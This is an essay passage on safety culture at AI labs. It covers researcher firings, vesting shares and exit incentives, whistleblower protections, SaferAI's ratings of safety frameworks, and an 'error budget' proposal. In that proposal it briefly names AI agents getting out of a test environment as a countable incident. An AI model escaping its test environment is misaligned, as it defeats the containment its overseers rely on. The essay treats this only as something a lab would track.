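According to the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). If that is the whole story, she lost her job after promptly admitting an inadvertent mistake, in contrast to the immunity given to pilots. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and has taken the researchers' side, and OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle the matter.

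The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. Colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what got the three fired, and a cautious person will avoid anything like it, including frank conversations with evaluators. The researchers themselves warned of this. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar uncertainty about a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, soon after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied.

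SB 53 might not have protected conversations with METR, because an outside evaluator is neither a government authority nor a manager at the company. A lab could fill this gap by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may tell the evaluator, and by letting someone outside the chain of command review any dismissal that follows. The written agreement would also protect the lab's legitimate secrets, since employees would know what they could not share.

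### Leaving, and what it costs

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Someone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so an employee's savings may depend on the success of the AI systems she is supposed to judge. This gives her a reason to hope the systems are safe. In Bénabou's model, people with such a stake and few ways out are the most prone to denial.

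OpenAI's former exit agreements went further, requiring departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. After press reports that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

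Anthropic promised later in 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 now also limits what such contracts can forbid, but only for certain disclosures, which don't include social media posts. Neither change affects unvested shares, so an employee who is two years from a large payment still has a strong incentive to stay and to look for reasons why staying is right.

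Making it easier to leave could improve judgment in two ways. People who can leave easily have less need to believe that everything is fine. Their managers also have more reason to listen because, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), complaints carry more weight when the complainer might leave. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts are in enough demand to choose their employer, and that they do move when they think a company isn't serious about safety.

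Hirschman also saw the drawback: if leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may leave first instead of fighting to fix it. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%. The average is 10%. If half of the worried researchers resign, the average becomes

(10 × 30% + 80 × 5%) / 90 ≈ 7.8%,

though nobody has changed their mind. The next debate about a release will also have half as many skeptics in it. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes several safety researchers walking away from leading labs within about a week in February.

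A resignation can still carry information out of the company. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him, so his exit may have made it easier for others to speak. It is unknown whether it changed any judgment inside Anthropic, and most people who quit will get far less attention.

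To keep more of what departing staff know, a lab could have someone outside management interview them about what they think the lab has underestimated and send the answers to the board. It could also let worried employees move to other work without losing their shares. Nobody seems to have tested either idea at an AI company.

### Promises on paper

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025.

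*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance, which includes risk culture, audits and board oversight, had the widest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. The median score was 20%, and a company that copied its best peers would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A worried employee at such a company may not know whom to tell, or whether that person could stop anything.

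These scores measure what companies had promised in writing, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company with an open culture but a short document would score badly, and a company could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs about speaking up. The criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to write down their procedures.

A safety culture grows out of who has power, what the company rewards and what happened to the last person who objected. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating it as something a company can install. A safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to challenge a senior one, but the challenge's success depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Engineers objected to launching Challenger, for example, and their managers overruled them.

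If that is right, a lab that opens a hotline and trains its managers to listen may change very little. It could even do harm, if executives take a quiet hotline as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. But the warning rests on case studies, mostly of disasters, and doesn't show that formal protections are useless, since the pilots' system began as a set of rules and people used it.

Kroll and colleagues themselves admire one formal rule, the "error budget" that large internet companies use to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for

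0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 ≈ 43 minutes

in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its 43 minutes, the team stops launching new features until it is reliable again. An engineer who wants to delay a launch doesn't have to win an argument about how worried everyone should be. Executives can usually overrule her, but the company makes this deliberately awkward by requiring a written review afterwards.

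The rule works partly because customers notice an outage at once, so reliability is good for business. A lab has no such monthly count for catastrophic risk. It could still set a limit on smaller failures that it can count, such as agents getting out of a test environment or hours with a filter switched off, and pause new internal uses of a model when failures exceed that limit. Staff would then know in advance that a report could change something. They would also have a new reason to hide incidents when the count is near the limit, so the lab would need to avoid punishing people who report their own mistakes and count an incident more heavily if someone else discovers it.

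### What dissent costs

Disagreement can harm a team even when the dissenter is right. In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of team conflict and found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied, much like teams with more personal conflict. A larger meta-analysis in 2012 by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn found that disagreement about the work did less damage, and sometimes went with better performance, when it didn't turn into personal conflict. Poor performance may also lead teams to argue more.

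A lab that handles dangerous information also needs to trust its staff not to share whatever they judge to be important, and OpenAI gave the need for trust as its reason for firing the three researchers. Hope keeps people working on hard problems, including making AI safe. A safety team told every week that its work is doomed may lose the people it most needs, and false alarms take time it could spend on real dangers.

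A lab can make criticism more welcome by hearing it early. In Bénabou's model, the critic is unwelcome because she speaks up late. If she raises the same doubt before the lab has trained its AI model or announced a release date, her colleagues can still act on it and have less reason to wish she had kept quiet.
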